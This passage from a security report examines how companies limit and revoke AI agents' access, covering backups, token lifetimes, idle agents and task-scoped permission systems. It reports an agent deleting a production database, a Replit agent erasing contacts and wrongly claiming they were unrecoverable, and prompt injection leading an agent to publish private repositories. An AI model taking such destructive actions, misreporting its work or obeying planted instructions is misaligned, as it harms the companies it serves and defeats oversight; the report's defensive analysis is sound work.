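A backup limits the loss from a deletion to whatever has changed since the last copy. Without Railway's disaster backups, PocketOS would have lost three months of bookings, but a nightly copy stored outside Railway would have limited that loss to a day's bookings at most. The Daily WTF points out that the three-month-old backup suggests PocketOS had once made copies outside Railway's system and then stopped.

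Backups need to be protected by a credential that the agent can't reach, and keeping them with a different provider is safer still. A company with its database and all its backups at one provider depends on that provider's security for both. In October 2026, an attacker got into Railway's own systems and decrypted stored settings from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026).

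A company should also know before an incident what it can restore. Crane believed that his recent data was gone when it wasn't. ZITADEL describes a similar error from 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit erased records of more than 1,000 contacts and then wrongly told the team that nobody could recover them. A practice restore would show what can be recovered more reliably than asking the agent.

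Backups help less against a thief with administrator access. They can't undo a data export, and restoring customer records doesn't remove an account the thief created. If a backup includes users and permissions and was made after the thief created the account, restoring it may bring back the account after the company has deleted it.

### Undo periods

Since the PocketOS incident, deletions through Railway's API have also had a 48-hour undo period. Railway (2026) announced that an "overeager agent" could no longer erase data with one request. It now delays the deletion of backups too. An undo period is particularly useful against mistakes because it works even when the agent has too many rights and nobody has predicted which ones it will misuse.

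The 48-hour period can end before anyone notices a deletion, though. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss an archive for weeks. Alerting a person whenever a deletion begins would make even a short period much more useful.

The recovery period also has to cover every way of deleting something. In April, Railway already had one for deletions made through its website, but the agent used the API instead. Some systems also let users end the period early. Roboflow, which sells tools for building image-recognition software, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, but users can empty the trash to delete them at once, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. An agent that deletes the wrong project probably won't go on to empty the trash,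 but an attacker might. To protect against both, a company using the agent has to withhold the right to empty the trash from the agent's account, and an account with full administrator access may be able to restore that right.

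## How long does access outlast the task?

Railway gives a customer 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the access that makes a deletion possible can last for months after an agent has finished its work. The task, the agent's session, the access token, the refresh token and the account all end at different times:

| Clock | What starts it | What normally stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The employee's request | The agent finishes or gives up |
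| Agent's session | The agent starts running or signs in | Someone closes it, or it times out |
| Access token | The platform issues it | Its expiry time, often about an hour |
| Refresh token or grant | The employee clicks "allow" | A long expiry period, or someone revokes it |
| Account | An administrator creates it | An administrator disables it |

An API key, which usually has no separate refresh token, works until it expires or someone cancels it. Many keys have no expiry date.

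### What the platforms document

A company that uses Salesforce decides how long its access tokens last. Salesforce's *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Flow* says that an access token stops working when the connected application's session times out, and that the application can then use its refresh token to start a new session. An older edition of Salesforce's developer guide and *Adjust Salesforce Session Timeout*, a help page from the Salesforce software maker Unaric, both say that by default the refresh token works until the user or an administrator revokes it.

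An administrator can limit how long a refresh token lasts, but access can continue after the limit passes because Salesforce checks it only when the application tries to use the token. In the guide's example, the refresh token expires after one hour, but a user who is already working can continue for two.

The Salesforce CLI, which lets developers control Salesforce by typing commands, connects by default with access and refresh tokens that never expire. In *Use the Default Connected App Securely*, Salesforce tells administrators to limit the refresh token to 90 days or less and the session to 15 minutes. A coding agent on a developer's computer may be able to run the CLI with the developer's saved sign-in.

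Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, according to *what are new default refresh token lifetime*, an undated Microsoft support thread. They normally come with access tokens that last about an hour, and the application gets a new refresh token each time it uses the old one. According to the same thread, a session token keeps a person signed in until someone revokes it, unless the company sets how often people must sign in again.

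According to Google's developer documentation in 2025, Google Workspace access tokens usually last an hour, and refresh tokens stop working after six months without use. Some events can end them sooner, such as a password change if the token gives access to Gmail.

Other providers let the customer choose. An administrator using one type of Okta sign-in server can set a refresh token to last from 10 minutes to five years, or forever, according to Okta's *Refresh token expiration behavior*.

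### A 15-minute task, six months later

Suppose the sales manager at the invented company connects an agent to her work accounts on Monday, March 2, 2026. The agent finishes a 15-minute task, and she forgets about it. Assume its session stays open for another half hour, each access token lasts an hour, and nobody uses the refresh tokens.

| Time | What ends | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 9:00 | Nothing, the task has just started | Everything |
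| 9:15 | The task | The session, all tokens and her account |
| 9:45 | The agent's session | All tokens and her account |
| 10:00 | The access tokens | The refresh tokens, which can obtain new ones |
| April 1 | A Salesforce refresh token with a 30-day idle limit | Microsoft and Google refresh tokens |
| May 31 | The Microsoft refresh token | The Google refresh token |
| September 2 | The Google refresh token | Anything without an expiry date |
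| No set date | Nothing | A Salesforce refresh token on the default setting, any permanent API key, and her account |

Even the 30-day limit is 2,880 times as long as the task. Most of the record-hours in the earlier worked example come from unused access after the task ends.

The dates also hold only if nobody steals a token. An idle limit restarts whenever anyone, including a thief, uses the token. ServiceNow calls this "rolling" expiration, as opposed to a fixed expiry date. When ServiceNow connects to another company's system, it stores the refresh token's expiry date but by default doesn't update it after each use. If the other system uses rolling expiration, an administrator who checks the stored date could think access has ended when it hasn't.

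### Salesforce's 30-day limit

The 30-day limit in the timeline comes from new rules for Salesforce's partners. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires partners to do the following, along with a measure that protects the one-time code in the OAuth exchange:

- **Rotation:** Salesforce replaces the refresh token each time the application uses it, and the old one stops working.
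- **Idle limit:** Salesforce cancels a refresh token after 30 days without use.
- **Address list:** Salesforce accepts a refresh token only from internet addresses that the partner has listed, up to a total of 256.

Rotation works well for an agent in daily use. If a thief copies the agent's refresh token on Monday night and the agent renews its access on Tuesday morning, the thief's copy stops working. If the thief uses the token first, the agent's copy fails instead. Salesforce tells developers that such a failure can be a sign of theft.

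A forgotten agent has neither protection because it never tries to renew its access. A thief can exchange its refresh token for a new one that lasts another 30 days, and the agent won't produce an error that might alert somebody. The list of allowed addresses could still stop him, unless he is working from inside the partner's network. But the list applies only to refresh tokens, so he could use a stolen access token from anywhere until it expired, unless the company had other address restrictions.

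Salesforce's partner rules set a deadline of May 11, 2026, but some partners took longer. Lightico (2026), one of the partners, told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the rules by June 25. Docusign (2026), which sells electronic signatures, was still introducing the changes in early August. A company should therefore check the settings of each connected application.

The rules cover only partner-provided applications that more than two customers use in their live Salesforce systems, so an agent that a company builds for itself isn't covered. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has a similar gap. Its *Expiring offline access tokens required for public apps April 1, 2026* requires expiring tokens for new public applications but exempts older ones and all custom applications. These exemptions are understandable because a sudden change could break software that nobody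 maintains, but such software is the most likely to have access that nobody needs.

### How access gets left behind

An agent can keep its pilot access when it moves into regular use, as in the earlier example of administrator rights. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access*, whose author works for the identity software company JumpCloud, adds that the original token stays active while people give the agent more tasks and more permissions to do them. Nobody has a reason to remove the permissions that only the pilot needed.

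Scheduled agents keep access between runs. An agent that spends 15 minutes each quarter preparing a report works for one hour a year, but a permanent key remains usable for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the company deletes the key after each run, someone has to set up the connection again.

When an employee leaves, the company normally disables her account, and any agent that depends on it stops working. This is safe but can interrupt work that her colleagues rely on. An agent with its own service account or API key keeps running after the only person who understood it has left. Delinea (2026) surveyed 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the United States and Britain, 879 of whom used AI in critical business applications. It found that "a sizable share" reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left. That phrase is too vague to show how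 common the problem is, but the survey does confirm that some companies have it.

People often create keys without an expiry date because it is convenient. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security company Token Security, discusses the company's finding that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Hard-coded credentials are written directly into the agent's configuration. Apelblat says hard-coding is still the quickest way to get a demonstration working, and that many of the business users who build agents don't understand OAuth. Hard-coding also makes a key harder to replace, because someone has to find every configuration that contains it.

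Finally, nobody may be responsible for the agent. Apelblat says the person using it may see only a helpful chatbot, while its settings contain a working connection to the company's data. In Delinea's survey of finance leaders, only 22% said their organisation had a single named owner for each application, recorded in one system. That figure covers applications rather than agents, but an agent connected to an application without an owner probably has no owner either.

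### How many agents are idle?

The most direct evidence comes from the *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report*, for which Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% for 180 days. For 19%, the agent's own settings contained an API key or token with no expiry date.

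Pogorelec notes that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly, so an idle agent hasn't necessarily been forgotten. An agent that runs every 91 days will have been idle for more than 60 days about a third of the time. A quarterly schedule can't explain 180 days without a run, so the 44% figure is better evidence of abandonment, although it may include agents that run once a year or that a company keeps for emergencies. The other 32% were idle for between 60 and 180 days, and some were probably waiting for their next run.

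Arrakis measured what agents had done, so its results don't depend on managers' memories. But its customers may not be typical, and a few large companies with many abandoned experiments could account for much of the total. Arrakis also benefits if idle agents look like a serious problem.

Token Security similarly found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used since they were created, although their credentials still worked. Arrakis's measure of idle agents would include one that ran every day for a year and then stopped, but Token Security's measure would not. Some of the unused chatbots may have been only a few days old.

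An idle agent can't make a mistake or read a malicious email, so the main danger is that someone steals its credential. The exception is an agent that an outsider can start. Arrakis found that about a quarter of dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request, without requiring proof of who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could run the agent. An attacker could then send malicious instructions to an agent its owner had forgotten, and the agent would carry them out with the access it still had.

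In a survey by Delinea (2026), 42% of 2,254 IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security. Some of these organisations waited for a scheduled removal or an audit, while others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. The leaders worked in eight countries, at organisations with at least 500 employees that use AI. Their answers reflect what they believe about their organisations.

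The other 58% may not remove access everywhere, since a company with automatic removal in only one system could truthfully say that it had it. The 42% may not have many idle agents either, because employees may disconnect some of them by hand. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* adds that 34% of the IT respondents said the latest AI access had come through a business team without supervision or an employee without formal approval, and an IT department can't reliably remove access that it doesn't know about.

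In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers by Delinea (2026), 59% of organisations said they lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other software accounts. Delinea sells such an alternative, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. But some of the respondents may be right, since a platform can leave its customers with few good choices, as Railway did with its tokens.

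### Do short-lived tokens solve the problem?

Besides making old copies useless, short-lived tokens remove access from an idle agent, provided that nothing can renew it.

How much short-lived credentials help during an attack depends partly on how quickly the company responds. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, the officers reported averages of about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. At those averages, a thief would have about 15 hours to use a permanent key, but at most one hour to use a one-hour access token that he couldn't renew.

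The Trellix figures cover all insider incidents, including those caused by careless or dishonest employees. AI or autonomous systems accounted for only 28% of incidents on average, so the figures could be too high or too low for agents. The figures are also estimates from security chiefs, who can't include incidents nobody discovered.

Other surveys suggest longer delays. In Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), 400 IT and security leaders in the United States and Britain gave an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week to contain the problem and repair the damage. In Delinea's September survey, 55% of organisations took at least a day to notice an agent going outside its intended scope. These surveys asked about different events, and both companies sell products that control agents' access. Palo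 Alto Networks (2026), another seller, says that disconnected identity systems alone add an average of 12 hours to each identity-related incident. That would be most of Trellix's 15 hours, so the figures are probably rough guesses. In the Drift theft, the tokens were revoked 12 days after the first known queries.

An attacker may not need even an hour, since PocketOS's agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. A short-lived token also does little against an attacker who hijacks the agent during its task, because the token is still valid. The damage then depends on which actions the token permits.

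A refresh token can also cancel out the benefit of short-lived access tokens, because a thief who steals both can get a new access token every hour. Context.ai's shutdown of its cloud environment, for example, didn't disable the OAuth tokens that the intruder had already copied. A company that advertises one-hour tokens may be leaving out the refresh token's lifetime, which matters more.

Short lifetimes also interrupt legitimate work, which encourages people to get around them. Nintex sells software that automates business processes. When Salesforce's 30-day limit reached its customers in August, Nintex warned in *Action required* (2026) that workflows with an expired connection might pause or fail. It suggested keeping the connection active with a workflow that performs some action in Salesforce about every 25 days.

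This advice helps customers whose quarterly workflows would otherwise fail, and Salesforce itself explains that renewing a token early gives it another 30 days. But the extra workflow removes the protection the idle limit was meant to provide. If everyone forgets about the connection, the workflow will keep renewing its access indefinitely. The connection would also look active in a study like Arrakis's, which measured the time since each agent's last run. For a quarterly job, it would be safer to let the access expire and have someone approve it again each quarter.

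### Finding idle access before an attacker does

An administrator can find much of this access in the platforms' settings. Salesforce's Connected Apps OAuth Usage page lists the connected applications and how many people use each one. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* recommends that the administrator install the applications she trusts and block the others. Zendesk, which makes customer support software, shows when an application last used each token.

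The last-used date is a good place to start, but it isn't enough to decide which connections to delete. The administrator should also check whether the connection runs on a schedule and ask its owner, if it has one. If nobody responds, she can disable the connection and wait until at least one quarter-end has passed before deleting it. A disabled connection is easy to turn back on if someone complains, and meanwhile a thief can't use it.

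Only 34% of surveyed organisations regularly audit or replace the credentials of service accounts and other software identities, according to *State of Identity Security 2026*, a report by the security company Sophos.

### How to cut off a compromised agent

In the Akeyless survey, 61% of organisations said they had cancelled or replaced an agent's credentials because they suspected exposure. Cancelling one credential may leave others working, so the order of the steps matters:

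1. **Stop the agent and its sessions.** The company should turn off the agent's schedule and webhooks too, so that nobody can restart it. It then has to end the agent's sessions in every connected application. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke a credential immediately but need more time to end the session, during which the agent may continue working.
2. **Revoke its grants, refresh tokens and keys.** This should follow within minutes, because an application with a working refresh token can start a new session. An access token may continue to work until it expires, so the company should check the logs for further requests.
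3. **Replace every secret the agent could read.** This includes passwords in files, emails and customer notes, even if there is no evidence that the agent opened them. Production passwords and administrator keys come first.
4. **Look for access the agent created.** An attacker may have used it to add a user, a permission, an API key, a connected application or a rule that forwards email. If the company finds a new account, it has to repeat the steps for that account.

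Replacing secrets before cutting off the agent's access is a mistake, because if the agent can still open the file where a developer saves the new password, the attacker gets that password too. Searching for new accounts before then is also risky, since the attacker can create another one after the search. If the agent had administrator access, though, a second person should start the search immediately, because the attacker may already be using a different account.

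Platforms differ in whether a new access token cancels the old one, and their rules can change. In Eloqua, Oracle's marketing software, requesting a new token used to cancel the previous one. Oracle's *Product Notice* announced that from May 2026 the earlier token would remain valid until its original expiry. A security team that relied on the old behaviour could renew a stolen token and wrongly believe it had disabled the thief's copy.

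The team should also save the logs before deleting anything. Deleting a compromised account can erase the record of how it was used, while disabling it stops the access and usually keeps that record.

### What stops working when access is revoked?

The disruption depends on who else uses the account:

| Account | What stops | What the company has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's account, OAuth grant only | That agent | Check what the agent could read, then reconnect it if it's safe |
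| Employee's account, signed-in browser | All of the employee's sessions | Help her sign in again, and replace passwords saved in the browser |
| Shared service account | Every agent and program that uses it | Issue new credentials and restart each one |
| Administrator account | Administrative work and any programs that use the account | Use an emergency account, and check every user, permission and connected application |

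Revoking one OAuth grant barely disrupts the sales manager's work. If the agent used her browser, she may lose access to her email and the customer database for part of a morning. The company can usually accept that, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

If ten agents share a service account and the security team spends an hour trying to identify the compromised one before stopping them all, the attacker can keep using the account during that hour.

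Disabling an administrator account may take only a minute, but the work afterwards can take days. At the invented company, someone would have to check 300 user accounts and all their permissions. If the account was the only one that could manage users, disabling it might lock the company out.

Revoking access can also stop a program that nobody notices until they need it. Spanning, which backs up Salesforce data, had to update its application in 2026 because of Salesforce's OAuth changes. Spanning's *Action required* warned that backups and restores might stop for customers who didn't install the update by June 10. A company that revokes a backup program's access during an incident could have the same problem. If its data were later deleted, it would lose everything added since the last successful backup.

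ITPro recommends having a tested way to suspend an agent and revoke its access. The test should use the real account at a quiet time, because a list of connected programs may be incomplete. If the invoice system stops when the team disables a shared account for ten minutes on a Sunday, the team has found a dependency it can fix before an attack.

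## Can access be limited to each task?

If an agent loses its access at the end of every task, the company has no old access to find and cancel later. In May 2026, Singapore brought together scientists, AI developers and government safety institutes. Guidance from the meeting recommends tying an agent's permissions to its current task instead of to a permanent identity, and requiring fresh authorisation for anything outside the task. A company can do this now for simple, repeated jobs if its platform lets it set permissions narrowly enough. It's much harder when an employee describes a task in her own words, because something has to turn those words into permissions.

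### A 20-minute grant for 25 records

Just-in-time access is access that a company issues when a task starts and withdraws when it ends. For the invented company's weekly update of 25 sales opportunities, it could work like this:

1. At 9:00 on Monday, the sales manager ticks 25 opportunities in a list and asks the agent to move their closing dates back by a week. Her request goes to the agent and, separately, to an access service, a program that the agent can't change.
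2. The access service works out the permissions: read and change the closing dates of those 25 opportunities for 20 minutes. It confirms that both the manager and the agent may do this, which is the intersection rule.
3. It obtains a token with those limits and no refresh token.
4. The agent sends its 25 changes. Before making each one, the database compares the action, the field and the record number with the token's limits. If the agent asked for an export, the database would refuse.
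5. The agent finishes at 9:15, and the access service cancels the token. If the agent crashes, the token expires at 9:20 anyway.

Even if the token lasted the full 20 minutes, it would expose about 8 record-hours, compared with 672,000 for the limited service account with standing access. A hijacked agent could still enter wrong dates for the 25 opportunities, but the company could restore the old dates from the database's history. The agent couldn't read the opportunities' notes, which might contain passwords.

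Common software for building agents lets a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default it doesn't check each request and its actual values before carrying it out. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found this in its audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. An agent with a tool for changing opportunities could therefore change any of them, unless the database enforced a narrower limit.

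The access service's task was easy in this example because a fixed rule can turn 25 ticks into 25 record numbers. If the manager had typed "tidy up the deals that slipped last month", the service would have had to work out which deals she meant and what tidying them up involved.

### What OAuth can express

Two extensions to OAuth help issue narrow tokens. Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program submit one token and receive another, for example one with fewer scopes or one for a different system. The new token can identify both the manager and the agent acting for her. Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) let a program describe the access it wants in detail instead of choosing from a list of scope names. The access service could use one to request permission to change a single field in 25 listed records.

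*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that these extensions help only if the server issuing the token can identify the agent's assignment and every receiving system can enforce the token's limits. If the customer database recognises only "read" and "change", a token meant for 25 opportunities can change every opportunity in the database. Railway's customers had this problem because even the narrowest token could delete a volume.

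Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that uses an older type of GitHub token. In every repository its user can open, the token's "repo" scope lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a report in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A newer type of token, limited to reading one repository, would have prevented this. But if the next task is to repair a failing build, the agent has to write code, so somebody has to issue a different token.

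The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more as needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). This limits how many scopes an agent has, but it can't make a broad scope narrower.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that even very detailed authorization requests aren't enough. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her bank balance to another account, nobody can put the amount in the token until the bank returns the balance. Issuing a new authorization for each step would solve this, but the user might then have to approve every step.

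### Can a classifier work out the permissions?

Noyan tested whether software could work out an agent's permissions from a written task. A language model generated 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs, from a list of 15 that includes reading the database and sending email outside the company. Four permissions are worth three risk points each, eight are worth two and three are worth one, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

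Noyan trained a classifier to read a task and predict which permissions it needs, using 500 of the tasks for training and the other 100 for testing. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model by today's standards. A separate rule limited each department to a fixed set of permissions. The table shows the average result for the test tasks.

| What limits the agent | Points removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
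|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Department rule | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier cut access by about three times as much as the department rule did, which supports the idea that most tasks need far less access than a job role provides. But the 84.4% score counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Adding the department rule to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, but only because the rule wrongly removed a needed permission from two more tasks.

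A better classifier would also barely raise the score. With both limits in place, the agent kept an average of 4.85 points, of which 4.32 were necessary and 0.53 were not. Because 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one point they needed, the true need was at least 4.55 points on average. A perfect classifier would therefore have removed at most about 85%, only slightly more than 84.4%, although it would have let all 100 tasks finish.

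Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using such a classifier to block permissions in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the permissions) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest had a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, in place of the trained classifier. With it, 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission, but precision was only 0.697.

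Coarse permissions caused some of the errors. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the unnecessary risk that the classifier left, and Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is. In another test, he replaced the classifier's decisions about outside email with a fixed list, which raised precision to 0.940 and cut the shortfall from 21% to 18%. Fixed rules for the riskiest permissions are probably more worthwhile than a larger classifier.

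An attacker who can influence the task description can also get more access than the task needs. For example, if a company turns customer emails into tasks, a customer could write that the agent must compare his details with the full customer list before correcting his address. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access when the description is poisoned. The experiment used only legitimate tasks, so it didn't measure how often this would happen. An access service can avoid part of the problem by reading only what an employee typed, though employees also paste in text from outside.

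As a backup, Noyan wrote rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading the database and sending requests to websites. The rules made no difference while the classifier was working. When it wasn't, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden combination. Checking only when the agent tries to use the second permission should therefore block far fewer tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

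### How MiniScope, Progent and PAuth decide

MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the permissions a task needs without using a language model. The agent first submits a plan listing the tools it would use. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers those tools and asks the user to approve any she hasn't already granted, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. It then checks each tool call against the approved scopes.

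The researchers generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the permissions instead of MiniScope, proprietary models scored 70% to 83% for finding the smallest set, and open-source models scored 20% to 34%. MiniScope's calculation added 1% to 7% to the agent's running time.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether a task can have more than one best set of permissions. Suppose a task would work with permission either to read every file or to edit files in one folder. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on how the designer weighs reading against editing.

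A bigger weakness is that the agent writes the plan. A hijacked agent can ask for tools the task doesn't need, and the user has to notice that they aren't needed. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't directly stop extra actions within an approved scope. If the sales manager approved a scope for changing opportunities, a hijacked agent could change all 8,000 of her opportunities.

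Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses explicit rules about what an agent may do. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's rules automatically but needs approval to widen them. As an example of the rules such systems enforce, Sharma and colleagues give a ban on agents emailing people outside the company without a manager's approval. They argue that general rules can't replace a limit based on the task. If a rule allows payments of up to $500 and the user asks the agent to pay $100, the agent could still pay $499.

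Sharma and colleagues' own system, PAuth, checks the values in each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account:

1. Each bank receives the text of the task. A language model at the bank translates it into a short program, and ordinary software then works out which requests the bank should expect.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a digital signature, so the agent can't change the figure without Chase detecting it.
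3. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100. Chase calculates a quarter of $400 and allows the payment. If the agent had asked to pay $101, or to pay somebody else, Chase would have asked the user first.

With PAuth, the customer database could check that each new closing date in the weekly update was exactly seven days after the old one. This could catch wrong dates that the 20-minute token would allow.

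The researchers tested PAuth on 100 simulated tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agent security. They also made 634 requests that didn't fit the tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment, and PAuth blocked them all. When the task descriptions included every detail, all 100 tasks ran without extra approval. With the original wording, only 71 did, because the other 29 descriptions left something out or referred to another document. GPT-4.1 did most of the translation, and GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made no errors on the parts they tried.

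PAuth is the most precise of the three systems, but in its perfect score, "stopped" means that PAuth asked the user, who could still click "allow". The researchers wrote the bad requests themselves and left the task descriptions clean, so they didn't test what happens when a user pastes malicious text into a task. PAuth relies on the user to review the task carefully before submitting it. Every service also has to install PAuth and run a language model on each task, at a cost of $0.002 to $0.038. A company can't use PAuth with an outside customer database until the provider adopts it or the company puts its own checking program in front of the database.

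### Filtering requests and replies

Millstone and colleagues at the data software company Redpanda built a checking program of this kind. It can refuse a request, reduce the number of records a search returns, or remove confidential fields before the agent reads the reply. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and the person who builds an agent can only reduce it.

They compared agents with and without the program in 3,621 trials, using four language models and simulated versions of ServiceNow and Jira, a website for tracking projects. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, the agent's answer contained an exact protected value, or the agent completed a forbidden change. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% without the program and 0.2% with it.

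The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost completions were legitimate work, but others had depended on access that the agent shouldn't have had. When the researchers counted only work that was both useful and safe, completion rose by 21.8 percentage points. Four answers still contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received and had apparently pieced together from other information. Removing a confidential field therefore isn't enough if the agent can work out its contents.

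The four experiments used different tasks and definitions of success, so their percentages can't be used to rank the systems. The table also shows what a hijacked agent could still do under each system during the weekly update.

| System | Security result | Effect on legitimate work | Still possible during the weekly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier and department rule | 84.4% of risk points removed | 23% of tasks lacked a permission | Anything the granted database permissions cover |
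| MiniScope | Every action stays within an approved scope | User confirms 18–60% of the time, in a simulation | Changes to other opportunities under the same scope |
| PAuth | All 634 bad requests stopped | 29 of 100 original tasks needed approval | Only the expected changes, if the translation is right |
| Redpanda's checking program | Failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2% | Completion fell from 79.1% to 60.9% | Whatever the company's rules allow |

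### Credential brokers

A credential broker, such as Glean's server or the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested, adds an agent's key to each request without showing it to the model. This keeps the key from leaking, but if a hijacked agent asks GitHub to delete a project, the broker will add the key to that request too. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger from prompt injection at 12 out of 25 with the vault, down from 25. That reduction seems too large, because the vault doesn't change which requests the agent can make.

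A broker is still a good place to enforce narrow permissions, because every request passes through it. Kenney and colleagues recommend using fixed rules there to check the address, the type of request, the amount of data and the user's rights. These checks can make up for a platform's coarse scopes. If PocketOS had put its Railway token in a broker that accepted only requests to add or remove web domains, the agent couldn't have used the token to delete the database.

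The restriction works only if the agent can't find another copy of the token. Anyone who broke into the broker could use the token's full authority. A narrow token from the platform is therefore safer than a broad token behind a broker, but many companies don't have that choice.

Brokers also need correct settings for each service. In one of Kenney and colleagues' tests, the vault sent the key for an economic data service in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the service rejected it. People may respond to such failures by pasting the key into the chat, which the broker was supposed to prevent.

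### Which actions should a person approve?

Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive requests. The list is sensible because most of these actions are hard to undo or can cause a lot of damage at once. "Changes to live systems" is too broad, though, because it includes easily reversed changes such as correcting one phone number in the customer database.

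Agent products ask users for permission at different points. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude asked before every tool use when a customer connected it to a custom server. OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only before high-risk actions, such as using the network. When users connected Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude, they approved a set of permissions once at the start.

Approving each request separately quickly becomes tiring. Among PAuth's 100 test tasks, 44 needed at least three requests and 26 needed at least five. The weekly update would need 25 approvals, and the sales manager would probably stop reading them after the first few. Approving the whole batch once, with a list of the old and new dates, would give her a better chance of spotting a mistake.

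Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of an agent's work in Gmail and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. That is better than asking every time, but 60% is still a lot for someone who uses an agent all day.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test would be to include some harmful requests and count how many users refused them. But at that approval rate, a company shouldn't assume that a person will catch the rare harmful request.

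The software that holds the request should write the message asking a person for approval, because a hijacked agent can describe an export as a routine backup. The message should state the actual values, such as "send 60,000 contacts to this address". Millstone and colleagues add that the approval should apply only to that exact request and go through a channel the agent can't read or forge.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work. Only 49% could see and audit everything their agents did.

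The 70% may include companies that dropped approval only for trivial actions, so it isn't necessarily alarming. Dropping approval is also reasonable when the agent's permissions are narrow and its actions are easy to undo. But when the survey asked organisations for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose defining exactly what an agent may do, the least popular answer. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most popular. Some of these companies may therefore have dropped human approval without putting a firm limit in its place.

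Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that defining a new agent's permissions is hard and that nobody wants to interrupt useful work. Companies therefore grant broad permissions and plan to restrict them once they understand the agent better, but in his experience they rarely do. A pilot with an end date would help, because the permissions would expire unless somebody renewed them.

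### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege for agents whose needs change during a task. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires after a fixed time and uses part of a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, and so do repeated requests. The agent's model is given these amounts, so it can choose a way to do the task that uses less of the budget or return a permission early.

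The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is reading text from untrusted sources, having access to sensitive data, and being able to send information out or change something. If the agent already has a share *φ* of the combination, the price is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *φ*)

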